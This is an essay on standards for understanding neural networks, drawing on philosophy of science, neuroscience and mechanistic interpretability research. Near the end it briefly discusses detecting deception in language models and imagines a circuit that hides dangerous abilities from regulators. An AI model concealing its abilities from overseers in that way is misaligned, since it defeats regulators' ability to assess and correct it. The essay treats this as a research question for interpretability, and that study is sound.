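# What it means to understand a neural network: standards of explanation from philosophy, neuroscience, physics and cognitive science

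## Neural networks, explanation and understanding

An artificial neural network is a computer program that turns one list of numbers into another through a long series of simple arithmetic steps. The input may represent the brightness of the pixels in a photograph or the words of a sentence, and the output may represent a label such as "cat" or a guess at the next word. The basic part of a network is the unit, which multiplies each number it receives by a fixed number called a weight, adds up the products and applies a simple rule to the total, often replacing a negative total with zero. For example, a unit that receives 2 and 3, with weights 0.5 and −1, gets a total of −2 and passes on 0. If the second weight were 1, it would pass on 4. The activation of a part of the network is the number it produces for a given input, or the list of numbers if the part has many units. Activations vary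 with the input, while the weights stay the same.

A neural network's weights start out random, and a training program, rather than a person, adjusts them. For each example, the program measures how far the network's output is from the desired one and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. It repeats this many millions of times. Large language models, the networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, train mostly on predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. Developers then train them to follow instructions and give answers that human raters prefer. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) describes how the network turns each token into a list of numbers that encodes what the token might mean, then passes the lists through a stack of layers that mix in information from earlier text. The list for "bat" might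 at first encode both the sport and animal meanings, then lose the animal meaning if "baseball" appeared earlier.

Anyone who holds a neural network's weights can compute its output for any input, read every activation along the way, alter one of them and run the network again with a perfectly repeatable result. Yet the people who build and study neural networks say that nobody understands them. Lillicrap and Kording (2019) put the puzzle most clearly in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* A few screens of code can define and train a network that recognises objects in photographs or plays strong Go. Lillicrap and Kording understand that code and teach students to understand it, but beyond pointing to the weights, they cannot say how the trained network tells a cat from a dog, and nobody they know feels able to either.

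Brain researchers usually attribute their difficulties to missing data, so a system with no missing data is a useful test. *On Simplicity and Complexity in the Brave New World of Large-Scale Neuroscience* (2015) considers artificial networks for which the investigator knows the full wiring, the dynamics of every neuron, the learning rule and every stimulus the network has received. The authors asked what a statement of understanding would look like even then, and how few of those measurements would have been enough to reach it. They doubted that the answers would carry over directly to brains, but thought that considering the question might change which experiments neuroscientists choose.

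Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, see the study of neural networks as reversing the usual order of science. A physicist observes the weather and looks for mathematics to describe it, whereas someone who studies a neural network already has the mathematics and does experiments to make sense of it. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, point out that one could in principle write out a whole language model as a single giant function, but that this would be useless for explaining what the model does in a particular context. They use the term "Re-description Fallacy" for treating such a restatement as if it settled what causes the behaviour.

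The disagreement arises partly because "understanding a network" can mean explaining different things. The thing to be explained, which philosophers call the explanandum, could be a single output (why did the model answer "Rome"?), a skill (how does it add?), or the course of training (why did it learn this before that?). Lillicrap and Kording, for example, think that researchers understand how such networks come about but have only the shallowest idea of how the finished networks work.

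### What it takes to understand something

Philosophers of science were long wary of the word "understanding". Carl Hempel, whose theory of explanation set the terms of debate in the mid-twentieth century, suspected that it named a feeling, which a bad explanation, such as a conspiracy theory, can produce as easily as a good one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) also cites work by the psychologist Frank Keil on people who think they know how a helicopter gets its lift, or how pedals drive a bicycle, but are badly wrong. The philosopher Henk de Regt replied to Hempel that the feeling is distinct from actual understanding, and a person can have either without the other. This distinction matters to the puzzle because Lillicrap and Kording describe part of it in terms of what people *feel* they grasp. The lack of that feeling would not show much about whether people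 understand the network. Lillicrap and Kording's complaint that they cannot say how the network does it is more telling.

On one account, which Ayonrinde and Jaburi take from the philosophers Michael Strevens and Kareem Khalifa, to understand something is to grasp an accurate explanation of it. Philosophers disagree about what grasping is. Catherine Elgin, de Regt and Daniel Wilkenfeld think of it as an ability. A mechanic who understands engines, for example, can make sense of one she has never seen and predict how changing one part will affect the rest. Khalifa agrees that understanding involves abilities but denies that they are special, since scientists use the same ones whenever they test an explanation against its rivals. This disagreement seems to matter little for the study of neural networks, because neither side would be likely to say that someone who can only recite a correct account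 of a network understands it.

De Regt's own account centres on whether scientists can use a theory. As de Regt, Cornelissen and colleagues (2026) restate it in *Scientific understanding across disciplines*, scientists understand a phenomenon if they have an explanation of it that rests on an intelligible theory, fits the evidence and does not contradict itself. A theory is intelligible if it has qualities that help these particular scientists use it, so it can be intelligible to one group and not to another. As a test, a theory is intelligible to scientists if they can recognise its characteristic consequences in qualitative terms, "without performing exact calculations". Chemists pass this test when they picture the regions where electrons are likely to be and see from the picture which molecules will react. They could do the exact calculation only for the tiniest molecules.

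A researcher would pass a similar test for a neural network by predicting, without running it, roughly what it will do with a new input or after a change to one of its parts. A file of weights doesn't help, because almost all anyone can do with raw weights is carry out the exact calculation. De Regt and colleagues regard the test as sufficient but not necessary for intelligibility, so failing it does not prove that a network cannot be understood.

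Wilkenfeld ties understanding to compression. In Ayonrinde and Jaburi's version, someone understands a series of observations if they have a shorter description from which they could regenerate the observations or predict new ones. For an ideal pendulum, one equation and the starting conditions replace an endless table of positions. Purely random data have no shorter description, so there is nothing in them to understand. Ayonrinde and Jaburi caution that a zip file is shorter than the original, yet having it doesn't obviously help anyone understand the contents. The shorter description also has to be one that a person can work with, which is close to de Regt's requirement.

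Lillicrap and Kording are pessimistic about understanding neural networks because they doubt that what a trained network does can be compressed into a short description. Tic-tac-toe allows 255,168 different games, but a player who follows three rules never loses. Nobody has found anything similar for Go, despite a long tradition of instruction books, and any short list of rules leaves out a great deal that would still improve play. They expect networks with broad, human-like abilities to be even harder to compress than Go, because so much of what such a network has to know is arbitrary. For example, balloons can be rubber or foil, children and clowns hold them, and a famous song has red ones, but these facts don't follow from any general principle. They also report that attempts to shrink networks that sort the photographs of ImageNet, a standard test collection, had not easily got below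 about 100,000 adjustable numbers, and that people could not understand even the shrunken networks.

This is a good argument against a compact account of everything a network knows, but a weaker one against a compact account of one skill, or of how a network looks up and combines facts, whatever those facts are. Lillicrap and Kording accept that good models are possible where the world is simple, and they leave open the possibility that someone will one day understand an ImageNet network. They were writing in 2019, before most of the research on how language models work internally.

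*What Is It That You Don't Understand?* (2026) argues, more radically, that the demand for rules is itself confused. On this view, natural language works because words are used inexactly, and networks owe their abilities to the same inexactness, so it makes no sense to look for the rule by which one neuron influenced one decision. The paper still accepts interpretation as a useful makeshift. The argument may be right about how a network uses a vague word, but it is hard to see how it could be right about addition, where an exact rule determines the correct answer and it is sensible to ask how the network reaches it.

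Any account of a neural network shorter than its weights leaves something out, and will therefore be false of the network in places. Can it still give understanding? In *An Anatomy of Understanding*, Elgin (2023) distinguishes the understanding that a single sentence can express from the understanding of a whole subject. She argues that understanding a subject cannot consist of true beliefs alone, because science reaches it through models, idealisations and distortions. The ideal gas model, for example, assumes that molecules take up no room and do not attract one another. This is false of every real gas, but physicists learn a good deal about gases from the model. In the abstract of another paper, reproduced by the Diversity Reading List, Elgin calls the demand for truth "unduly restrictive". *The truth about better understanding?* replies that a theory on which only truths give understanding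 can deal with false theories and idealisations too. A defender of truth could say, for instance, that physicists learn from the ideal gas the true claim that the size of the molecules makes little difference in ordinary conditions.

Neural networks raise a practical problem that is somewhat separate from this dispute. Physicists know when the factors they neglect start to matter (at high pressure, for example) and roughly by how much. Someone who explains a network often doesn't know whether the part left out is noise or a second behaviour that would show up on other inputs. So even a reader who sides with Elgin should want some idea of where a simplified model stops working, not just a model that mostly works.

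### Four kinds of explanation

Hempel and Paul Oppenheim held in 1948 that to explain an event is to deduce it from true premises, including at least one law of nature that the deduction needs. For example, we can explain why a gas expanded by deducing it from the facts that someone heated it at constant pressure and that all gases expand under those conditions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation* contrasts this law with another of Hempel's examples, the generalisation that all members of the Greensbury School Board for 1964 are bald. Even if that generalisation is true, it is accidental and does not explain why any member is bald. For Hempel, a law matters to an explanation because anyone who knew the law and the circumstances would have expected the event.

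Neural networks are an awkward case for this view. The weights and the input determine the output, so in one sense anyone who has both should expect the output. But the weights are particular facts about one network, and seem closer to the school board example than to the gas example. Laws would have to come from somewhere else, such as the physics-style theory of training called learning mechanics.

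On James Woodward's account, X is a direct cause of Y if some possible intervention on X would change Y, or the probabilities of Y's values, while everything else stays fixed. For example, turning up the heating raises a thermometer's reading, but raising the reading with a match does not warm the house, so the heating affects the reading and not the reverse. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* notes that interventionists can accept that some explanations are not causal. The account suits neural networks unusually well because anyone can change one number in a network and leave all the others alone, whereas experimenters working on a brain or an economy can only approximate this, and with effort.

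A mechanistic explanation, in the sense that Peter Machamer, Lindley Darden and Carl Craver gave the term in 2000, describes the parts of a thing, what each part does, and how they work together to produce the behaviour. A clock keeps time because a spring drives a train of wheels and a catch lets them advance one tooth with each swing of the pendulum. Millière and Buckner stress that a mechanistic explanation does more than redescribe the behaviour or show that it fits a regularity, since it also identifies what people could change to control the behaviour. Mechanistic interpretability, the research field that tries to explain a trained network's behaviour by its internal representations and computations, takes its name from this idea. Researchers in practice find out what a part does largely by intervening on it.

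Functional explanations account for a part by what it is for. For example, the heart has valves so that blood does not flow backwards. Engineers use such explanations constantly, and break a device down into functions before they look at its materials. Functional explanations of neural networks require more care. A designer gives the parts of a kettle their purposes, and natural selection does something similar for hearts, but Ayonrinde and Jaburi describe neural networks as "grown" rather than built. Training keeps whatever lowers the error. That may be enough to say that a unit is *for* detecting curves, but the claim needs an argument beyond the fact that the unit responds to them.

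### Marr's levels, with a pocket calculator

The vision scientist David Marr proposed in 1982 that fully understanding an information-processing system requires analysing it at three levels. Suppose someone adds two prices on a pocket calculator by entering 27 + 48, and it displays 75. The computational level concerns what problem the device solves and why that problem is the right one. The calculator does addition, which is right because the user wants the total, and the total should be the same whichever price is entered first. The algorithmic level concerns how the device represents the numbers and what steps it takes from input to output. It might keep the decimal digits separate, add 7 and 8, write 5 and carry 1, or it might convert both numbers to binary and add them that way, and the display would look the same. The implementation level concerns the physical parts, such as transistors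 on a chip or toothed wheels in an old desk machine. Someone could study the complete wiring diagram for a long time without seeing which procedure the calculator follows.

Researchers disagree somewhat about how the three levels apply to neural networks. Ayonrinde and Jaburi place the multiplications of activations by weights, and the hardware that carries them out, at the implementation level. They say we know essentially everything about that level formally, and that the gap lies at the levels above. Keller and Eisenmann count the same multiplications as a well-defined algorithm. They add that people tend to think they also know the problem the network solves, because they wrote the training objective themselves. On that reading, all three levels seem understood, yet language models keep showing abilities that nobody predicts from the objective, the data and the architecture.

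Ayonrinde and Jaburi's placement seems more useful. Two networks of the same design go through the same sequence of operations even if only one can add, so the sequence cannot explain why that network can add. The training objective does not settle the computational level either. "Predict the next token" covers almost any problem a text can pose, so it does not specify which problem a model is solving when it completes a particular sentence.

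### Why disciplines bring different standards

Philosophers, neuroscientists, physicists and cognitive scientists have all applied their methods to neural networks, bringing standards developed for other subjects. De Regt and colleagues compare nine disciplines. Physicists build models of particular phenomena on a set of fundamental theories, such as Newtonian mechanics, electromagnetism and statistical mechanics, and value the prediction of new phenomena most. Neuroscience has no such theories. Ian Gold and Adina Roskies called it "theory-poor but model-rich", and de Regt and colleagues attribute this to the complexity of the brain, which no single framework has captured. Neuroscientists therefore borrow mathematics from other fields and fit it to one question at a time, and interpreting it takes considerable judgement. In a "small-world" network, for example, a few steps lead from any node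 to any other. Tight local clusters joined by a few long links produce this property, as do modules nested inside larger modules, but the two structures call for different interpretations of the brain.

Fields also differ in the kinds of explanation they prefer. In this survey, explanation by general law appears only in theoretical physics, and explanation by function only in the life sciences, psychology and engineering. Causal explanation appears everywhere except in mathematics. Psychological theories mostly explain how something could come about. Engineers who explain a failure mainly want to know what to change in the design. Astrophysics has perhaps the closest parallel to a neural network. An astrophysicist can simulate a star from known physics, get the right brightness, and still not know which part of the model produced it.

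De Regt based his theory mostly on cases from the history of physics. To include the other disciplines, he and his co-authors replace "theory" with "representation" in the criterion for understanding. The new criterion covers a great deal but may settle less, because a physicist's equation for training and a neuroscientist's diagram of connections could both meet it, and the criterion alone would not help anyone choose between them.

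Nguyen (2026), in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, describes artificial intelligence as a field that spans computer science, statistics, engineering, cognitive science, neuroscience and philosophy, each with its own standards and aims. Nguyen also notes that the field has an advantage over physics, because a physicist's model may fail to match the material object, whereas a neural network is its mathematics and code. The main limit on prediction is that people cannot make sense of the mathematics. Researchers have some dependable regularities, for instance that more computing power tends to improve performance, but these hold within closely related settings. Nothing in the field applies as broadly as the law of gravity, which covers both a falling stone and the Moon. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) applies Thomas Kuhn's term "pre-paradigmatic"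 to mechanistic interpretability, meaning that it has plenty of intriguing results but little agreement on concepts or framework.

### The tools and their names

Nearly every attempt to explain a network uses the terms "feature" and "circuit". A feature is a variable that the network supposedly computes and encodes in its activations, such as "this text is in French" or "the number ends in 6". Features usually don't correspond to single units, so researchers often look for them as directions in activation space, which are weighted mixtures of many units' activations. Ayonrinde and Jaburi liken features to subatomic particles, which scientists posit to explain what they can observe. A circuit is a subset of the network's components and connections that researchers claim carries out one task.

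A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to read a piece of information out of activations, such as whether a word is a noun or a verb. A successful probe shows that the information is there, but Millière and Buckner explain that it doesn't show that the network represents or uses it. If someone threw block letters into a pond, a person with good enough equipment could work out the word from the ripples, even though the pond does not represent the word or do anything with it.

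In ablation, researchers remove or neutralise a component, often by setting its activation to zero or to an average value, to see how the output changes. This is the counterpart of a lesion in neuroscience. In activation patching, a more delicate method, they run the network on two inputs, say "The capital of France is" and "The capital of Italy is", copy one activation from the second run into the first, and check whether the answer changes from Paris to Rome. If it does, that activation carried information about which country the input named, and the network used it.

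A sparse autoencoder is a network that researchers train to reconstruct another network's activations as combinations of a few features from a very large set. They then try to name each feature by looking at the inputs that activate it. Like a probe, a sparse autoencoder by itself shows only what someone can read out of the activations. To learn whether the network uses a feature, researchers still have to ablate or change it and observe the output. Even a successful intervention does not show that the steps proposed in an explanation match the network's own from layer to layer, a property that Ayonrinde and Jaburi call explanatory faithfulness.

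## Philosophical definitions of a good explanation of a network

An explanation can match a network's own steps only if the network has steps that a person could state. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that it does. On their "Explanatory View", a network that performs well on new inputs has learned regularities from its training data, and its internal workings already contain the reasons for its outputs. They contrast this with what they call the classical view of machine learning, which treats a network as an oracle whose predictions can be trusted only for outside reasons, such as its track record. An investor who gets a stock tip from an oracle may know that its earlier tips did well but learns nothing about the company. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call the ideal account of a network's internal workings over some range of inputs an "ur-explanation" (the German prefix *ur-* means "original"). If such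 an account exists, researchers can look for it, and a plausible story about the network can be wrong even if it fits the outputs.

An ur-explanation describes computations over representations, so Ayonrinde and Jaburi need a way to tell when activations represent something. They adapt one from the philosopher Jacqueline Harding. Suppose a researcher thinks that certain activations represent that a text is in French. A probe should be able to read the language from them, and the network should do worse at its task if the researcher removes that information. Copying the activations from a French text into a run on an English one should also make the network more likely to treat the English text as French, because a representation of a text's language must be able to misrepresent it. The ripples in Millière and Buckner's pond pass only the first of these three tests.

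### Matching the steps as well as the outputs

An explanation E of a network M predicts the state sᵢ of the computation at each layer i, for inputs from a distribution D, such as sums of two two-digit numbers. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call E explanatorily faithful to M over D to the extent that these predicted states closely match the network's activations xᵢ. Behavioural faithfulness requires only that the outputs agree.

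Two programs can produce the same outputs in different ways. Selection sort finds the smallest number in a list and swaps it with the number in first place, then swaps the smallest remaining number into second place, and so on. Insertion sort goes through the list from left to right and slots each number into its place among those before it. Both return the same sorted list for any input, but their intermediate steps differ. Given 4, 3, 2, 1, selection sort has 1, 3, 2, 4 after one step, while insertion sort has 3, 4, 2, 1. If a network used selection sort, a description of insertion sort would match its outputs exactly but be wrong about how it works.

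The mistake would show up if someone overwrote the first number with a 9 after the first step. Selection sort never revisits the first position, so it would end with 9, 2, 3, 4. Insertion sort would keep moving smaller numbers past the 9 and end with 1, 2, 9, 4. A researcher who believed the wrong account would predict the wrong effect, which is a practical reason to care about the steps.

Real networks are harder to compare with an explanation because their activations are long lists of numbers, while the explanation's states are more like "the last digit is 6". Someone has to decide how to translate one into the other and how close a match is close enough, and the definition doesn't specify either. Ayonrinde and Jaburi more or less accept this. They cite Dmitry Vaintrob's remark that one can interpret a network only at a given scale of precision, and add that the measure of precision is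 also a choice.

A complete record of the network's calculations would be perfectly faithful, since it would match every activation exactly. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call such a record the "straightforward explanation" and point out that it amounts to a proof that the network gives a particular output for a particular input. But it explains no more than Millière and Buckner's single giant function, so a good explanation needs more than faithfulness.

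Ayonrinde and Jaburi borrow the "no miracles" argument from the philosophy of science to argue that a network has a single ur-explanation. Hilary Putnam held that the success of scientific theories would be a miracle if they were not at least roughly true. Ayonrinde and Jaburi reason that a network's success on new inputs would likewise be a miracle if its representations corresponded to nothing in the world. They then apply the argument to researchers' explanations, reasoning that it would be a strange coincidence if an explanation predicted the activations at each layer, remained accurate under intervention, and was still badly wrong. This second step seems reasonable, and is roughly how anyone would decide between the two sorting programs. But neither step shows that only one explanation could pass these tests, and there is evidence that several can fit the same network.

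### Four conditions

Ayonrinde and Jaburi count an explanation as mechanistic interpretability only if it is model-level, ontic, causal-mechanistic and falsifiable.

A model-level explanation is about the network alone. A language model takes in text and gives a probability for each possible next token. A chatbot is a larger system that adds a rule for picking the token and often includes search tools or several models working together. The condition excludes explaining a chatbot's answer by the reasoning it writes out first, its "chain of thought". Ayonrinde and Jaburi admit that the restriction is partly an accident of how the field developed. It is also limiting, because people use systems rather than bare models. A group of interacting AI agents, like a flock of birds or a market, might do things that nobody could explain by studying the agents one at a time.

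An ontic explanation refers only to things that exist in the model. Saying that a push from the aether made a pen fall off a desk names a cause, but the explanation is not ontic because the aether does not exist. The condition also excludes rules of thumb and idealisations that help people predict a network without corresponding to anything in it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi give the example of work by Vikrant Varma and colleagues on "grokking", in which a network that has memorised its training examples starts, much later, to get new ones right. Varma and colleagues explain this using a hypothesised measure of how efficient different circuits are.

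This is probably the most debatable condition. On Elgin's view, an idealised account of a network might help people understand it, as the ideal gas model helps them understand real gases. Ayonrinde and Jaburi can reply that they are defining one kind of research, not all understanding. They say that work outside their definition may be just as valuable.

A causal-mechanistic explanation gives an unbroken chain of steps from cause to effect. "The cube is heavy because it is made of tungsten atoms" doesn't qualify, because it refers to real things but gives no steps. Appeals to laws, like Hempel's about heated gases, don't qualify either, nor do correlations or purposes. This standard excludes some methods for studying networks, such as grouping inputs into clusters and treating a typical member as a guide to the rest, or searching activations for concepts that the researcher chose in advance.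 It also excludes David Chalmers's proposal to interpret AI systems in terms of attitudes such as belief.

Finally, a falsifiable explanation makes predictions that could turn out wrong. Even clustering meets this condition, since anyone can check how well the clusters predict the network's outputs. Falsifiability therefore depends more on how researchers use a method than on which one they choose. Suppose a researcher labels a feature "formal language" after looking at a few inputs that activate it, then broadens the label whenever a casual text activates it too. No input could then count against the label, and nobody could use it to predict what will activate the feature.

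### Whether people could understand the explanation

A network could have an ur-explanation that no one can understand. Some of the concepts a network uses may be unfamiliar to people but learnable with effort and a good explanation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi use the term "alien concepts" only for those that affect the network's behaviour and that no person could ever understand. Their Principle of Explanatory Optimism is the conjecture that such concepts matter little. In its strong form, people can understand everything important to the behaviour of a suitable kind of intelligence, and in its weak form, most of it. Both forms assume people have plenty of time, notes and other aids.

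Ayonrinde and Jaburi think the field needs at least the weak form to be true, because nobody could explain a network to people who couldn't understand most of its important concepts. They leave it to others to argue that it is true. They also don't define the class of intelligences that the principle covers, so nobody can really test it yet. They suggest that a human-readable explanation should be short, and that its length should grow more slowly than the number of parameters in the network. Lillicrap and Kording's doubts about compression are therefore a problem for the strong form in particular.

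Researchers may not have to wait for an answer. They can explain one skill at a time and see how far they get. A principle could be false of intelligence in general and still hold for the skills they care about.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi concede several other limits. No general procedure will find the best explanation for every network and every purpose. For example, someone certifying a safety-critical system needs more precision than someone who wants to nudge its outputs. Researchers also make theoretical assumptions without noticing. Anyone who trains a sparse autoencoder assumes that features are directions in activation space and that only a few are active at once. Finally, a correct low-level explanation may not lead to a useful high-level one, just as a physicist who knows the laws of particles might be unable to derive thermodynamics from them.

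These concessions are in slight tension with the idea of a single ur-explanation, but they don't contradict it. Explanations of a network can differ in scale and purpose, as maps of a city do, but an explanation that misdescribes the network is wrong whoever uses it.

### Choosing between explanations

The four conditions determine which explanations count as mechanistic, but not which are good. In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) discuss two teams who explained the same network by incompatible mechanisms. They propose choosing between such explanations using a list of "explanatory virtues", properties that make an explanation more likely to be true, which they draw from four philosophical traditions.

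On the Bayesian approach, a good explanation makes the observed data probable (accuracy), makes definite predictions that rule out other possibilities (precision), and was plausible to begin with (its prior). Accuracy has two parts. One is how well the explanation accounts for each observation alone, and the other, co-explanation, is what it gains by accounting for them together:

co-explanation = log [ P(x₁, …, xₙ | E) / (P(x₁ | E) × … × P(xₙ | E)) ]

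Suppose an explanation implies that a network has a 50% chance of getting each of two sums right, but will get both right or both wrong because it uses one circuit for both. The probability that it gets both right is then 1/2, whereas it would be 1/4 if the two results were independent. If the network does get both right, the explanation's co-explanation is the log of the ratio of these probabilities, which is log 2. Unification is the average co-explanation over the data one would expect if the explanation were true.

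Ayonrinde and Jaburi take three virtues from Thomas Kuhn: consistency, simplicity and fruitfulness. An explanation is fruitful if it succeeds with data that were not available when it was devised. Simplicity could mean how few things the explanation posits, how short its description is, or how short a program could generate it, and these measures can rank explanations differently. They also adopt the physicist David Deutsch's requirement that an explanation be hard to vary and Karl Popper's requirement that it be falsifiable. An explanation that someone can patch whenever new data contradict it explains little. Formally, an explanation is hard to vary if no small edit would increase its log accuracy minus its complexity. The last virtue, from Hempel and Oppenheim, is an appeal to general laws. Ayonrinde and Jaburi suggest that a researcher who only catalogues a network's features is like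 a biologist who names every beetle in a forest without learning how beetles evolved.

They then rate four methods. Clustering gives simple, testable explanations but no mechanism. Sparse autoencoders do well on accuracy and offer some co-explanation, since one set of features must account for all the activations in a layer. However, researchers can enlarge the set without much justification, and features that help reconstruct the activations may hardly affect the network's output, so these explanations are not clearly hard to vary. Circuits do well on accuracy and falsifiability but badly on unification, because researchers tend to study one task at a time and have no general laws about which circuits to expect. Compact proofs rate best. Researchers turn an explanation into a mathematical guarantee that the network's accuracy is at least a certain level, and a good explanation allows a tighter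 guarantee with a shorter proof. Nobody yet knows how to get informative guarantees for much larger models.

The ratings are more useful as a guide to what researchers neglect than as a ranking. Ayonrinde and Jaburi assign ticks and crosses from a rubric and do not compute the formulas for each method. It isn't obvious how to calculate the probability of an activation from a circuit diagram. Compact proofs are also a way to check explanations found by other means, so they don't really compete with the other three methods.

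It is also unclear whether a simpler explanation of a network is more likely to be true. Training may leave the network with a clumsy mixture of shortcuts, in which case a tidy account would be wrong. We should probably use simplicity only to choose between explanations that fit the activations about equally well.

### Understanding as an ability

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) is a review that combines the views of researchers at AI companies, universities and non-profit groups. Under its definition, people understand how a network makes decisions when they can use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, "even on arbitrary inputs", or to achieve other practical goals. These include monitoring a system for dangerous behaviour, editing it to behave differently, predicting which abilities it will learn, and extracting knowledge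 that people lack, such as how proteins fold.

Under this definition, understanding depends on whether a person can use the explanation, so someone with a perfectly faithful account that is too long to use does not understand the network.

The word "or" makes the definition rather lenient, though, because success at one practical goal would be enough. An engineer might discover that adding a certain pattern to a chatbot's activations makes it more polite, and use this reliably without knowing why it works. Sharkey and colleagues could answer that their definition requires knowledge of the mechanism, and that the engineer has little. That is a good answer, but it again raises the question of whether an account of the mechanism is true. Someone who wrongly believes that the selection-sort network uses insertion sort can predict its every output without knowing how it works. The two definitions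 are therefore more similar than they seem, and differ mainly in how much of the mechanism a person has to get right. Some researchers go further and would judge explanations largely by their usefulness.

### Whether there is one right way to divide a network

Sharkey and colleagues describe reverse engineering as breaking a network into parts, proposing what each part does, and testing the proposals. They write of carving the network "at its joints". Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, object that this phrase assumes there is one natural way to divide a network. To show what philosophers could contribute, they discuss three open problems from Sharkey and colleagues' review: how to divide a network into parts, what features are, and how to detect deception.

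On the first problem, Williams and colleagues point out that biologists are used to mechanisms inside mechanisms. A neuron's firing is a single event in an account of a brain circuit, but it also has a mechanism, in which ion channels open and close. Neither account is more mechanistic than the other, and which one matters depends on the researcher's aims. A sparse autoencoder may produce one broad feature or several narrower ones, depending on how researchers set it up. Many researchers treat this "feature splitting" as a sign that they have not yet found the true features. Williams and colleagues think it may only show that there are several useful levels of detail.

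This is a good argument against an ur-explanation with a single correct level of detail, but an explanation can still be wrong. We can accurately describe selection sort as moving the smallest remaining number forward, or list its individual comparisons, but it would be false at any level to say that it slots each number into place among those before it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi could accept many true descriptions and still deny that two incompatible ones are both right. They would have more trouble with two accurate ways of dividing a network where neither is a finer version of the other.

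Williams and colleagues distinguish two meanings of "feature" that researchers often confuse. The word may refer to something inside the network, such as a direction in activation space, or to what that thing represents, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. Philosophers call the first the vehicle of a representation and the second its content. Whether a language model represents anything about its user is a question about content, while whether it uses one unit or many to do so is a question about vehicles.

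Philosophers usually say that deceiving someone means intentionally causing them to believe something false, so a deception detector has to do more than identify false statements, which also occur in fiction and honest mistakes. Early researchers trained probes to separate true statements from false ones and described the results as reading the model's beliefs. The philosophers Ben Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann found that the probes generalised badly. They also argued that information counts as a belief only if the system uses it to guide behaviour. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark then built new datasets and used interventions to check whether the model's outputs depended on the information the probes detected.

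That example is also the best reply to the objection that interpretability researchers can do the philosophy themselves. They could have, but philosophers noticed the gap, and the experiments improved. Williams and colleagues point out that even a perfect detector would leave an ethical question. A circuit that hides dangerous abilities from regulators and one that withholds people's home addresses both conceal information, but developers would presumably want to keep the second circuit.

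### Explanations made in use

Pafla, Larson and colleagues (2026) argue in *Embodied Explainability and Ontological Obstacles* that people come to understand a system by acting with it, often together with others, as they change something, see what happens and fix what went wrong. On this view, people who want to explain a language model's answers should not look mainly inside the model.

They imagine a clinic that uses a score to decide which patients with chest pain should see a heart specialist the same day. An abnormal heart tracing adds 1 point, a raised level of troponin (a protein that indicates heart damage) adds 1, and being over 65 adds 0.5, while a clear cause unrelated to the heart subtracts 1. A patient needs 2 points. One patient over 65 with an abnormal tracing scores 1.5. When the troponin result comes back high, the nurse changes one field and the score rises to 2.5, so anyone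 can see what changed the decision. The clinic then adds a chatbot, and a doctor asks it what would happen if only the troponin result were different. It replies that this depends on the overall picture. Its reasons sound sensible, but the staff cannot test them by changing one fact at a time.

Pafla and colleagues argue that looking inside the chatbot would not solve this problem, partly because researchers bring their own categories with them. They name the features and group them by hand, and may then treat the labels as discoveries about the network. This is a fair warning, but experiments can partly address it. If a label existed only in the researcher's mind, changing the feature would not reliably change the output in the way the label suggests. Such tests still can't show that the researcher's grouping was the only reasonable one.

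But the clinic example seems to support looking inside a model more than Pafla and colleagues allow. The nurse can rely on the score because the system adds up the same points it displays. If the clinic displayed those points beside a neural network that reached its decisions some other way, the staff could still edit the same fields, but the display would eventually mislead them. Pafla and colleagues limit their claim to open-ended chat, and they accept that looking inside helps experts find and fix faults. They also think larger models could become explainable in use if designers let people edit the intermediate steps.

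In another of their imagined cases, people in a clinic's waiting room start arguing because an AI assistant keeps calling patients out of turn. The assistant lists medical reasons, which doesn't help. A clerk restores order by announcing that there has been a bus accident, that the next two calls will be emergencies, and that ticket numbers will apply again after that. One could object that, with more information, the assistant could have made the same announcement. Pafla and colleagues answer that more information helps only if it lets the assistant take part in the situation as the clerk does. They may be right about what a waiting room needs, but the clerk was explaining the queue, and her announcement would have worked equally well however the assistant had ranked the patients.

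## Neuroscience methods tested on a microprocessor and on untrained networks

Researchers can test whether their methods find good explanations by trying them on a system that people already understand and seeing whether they arrive at the known answer. Two neuroscientists did this with a computer chip. Their result matters for neural networks because neuroscience and neural network research share ablation and many other methods. Keller and Eisenmann point out, for example, that a linear probe is essentially the same as multi-voxel pattern analysis, in which researchers train a classifier to infer something from a brain scan, such as what a person is looking at.

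Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tested neuroscience methods on the MOS 6502, the processor of the Apple I and the Commodore 64. A team called Visual6502 had removed the chip's casing, photographed the silicon under a microscope and worked out how its 3,510 transistors (electrical switches) connect. A simulation built from this wiring diagram gives the state of every transistor and the voltage on every wire, about 1.5 gigabytes of data per second, so missing data could not explain a method's failure.

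The chip's "behaviours" were the video games Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. The simulator was too slow for anyone to play them, so Jonas and Kording studied ten seconds of each game starting up.

They also described what a satisfying understanding of the chip would look like, which was easy because most computer science students learn it. The processor fetches an instruction from memory, such as "add the contents of register A to those of register B", where a register is a small store that holds one number. A decoder turns the instruction into signals that switch on the right parts of the chip, the arithmetic unit does the sum, and the result goes into a register or back to memory. Then the cycle starts again. The arithmetic unit contains an adder, which is made of smaller adders for single binary digits. These are made of logic gates, each made of a few transistors. Jonas and Kording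 hoped that neuroscience's methods would at least lead towards this description.

### What each analysis found

The first analysis used the chip's wiring. Neuroscientists sometimes sort neurons into types by their pattern of connections, and an algorithm for doing this found several types of transistor in the part of the chip that holds three of the registers. Some types matched real roles. One contained the transistors that store information in time with the chip's clock, and another contained those that control how the registers exchange data with the rest of the chip. But the chip has only one physical type of transistor, and nobody could work out from these groups how the chip repeatedly fetches and carries out instructions.

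For the lesion study, Jonas and Kording disabled each transistor in turn by forcing it to stay on, then checked whether each game got far enough to draw its first picture. Disabling any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference to any game. Another 186 each stopped exactly one game, 200 stopped two, and 1,560 stopped all three. (These published counts add up to 3,511, one more than the number of transistors.)

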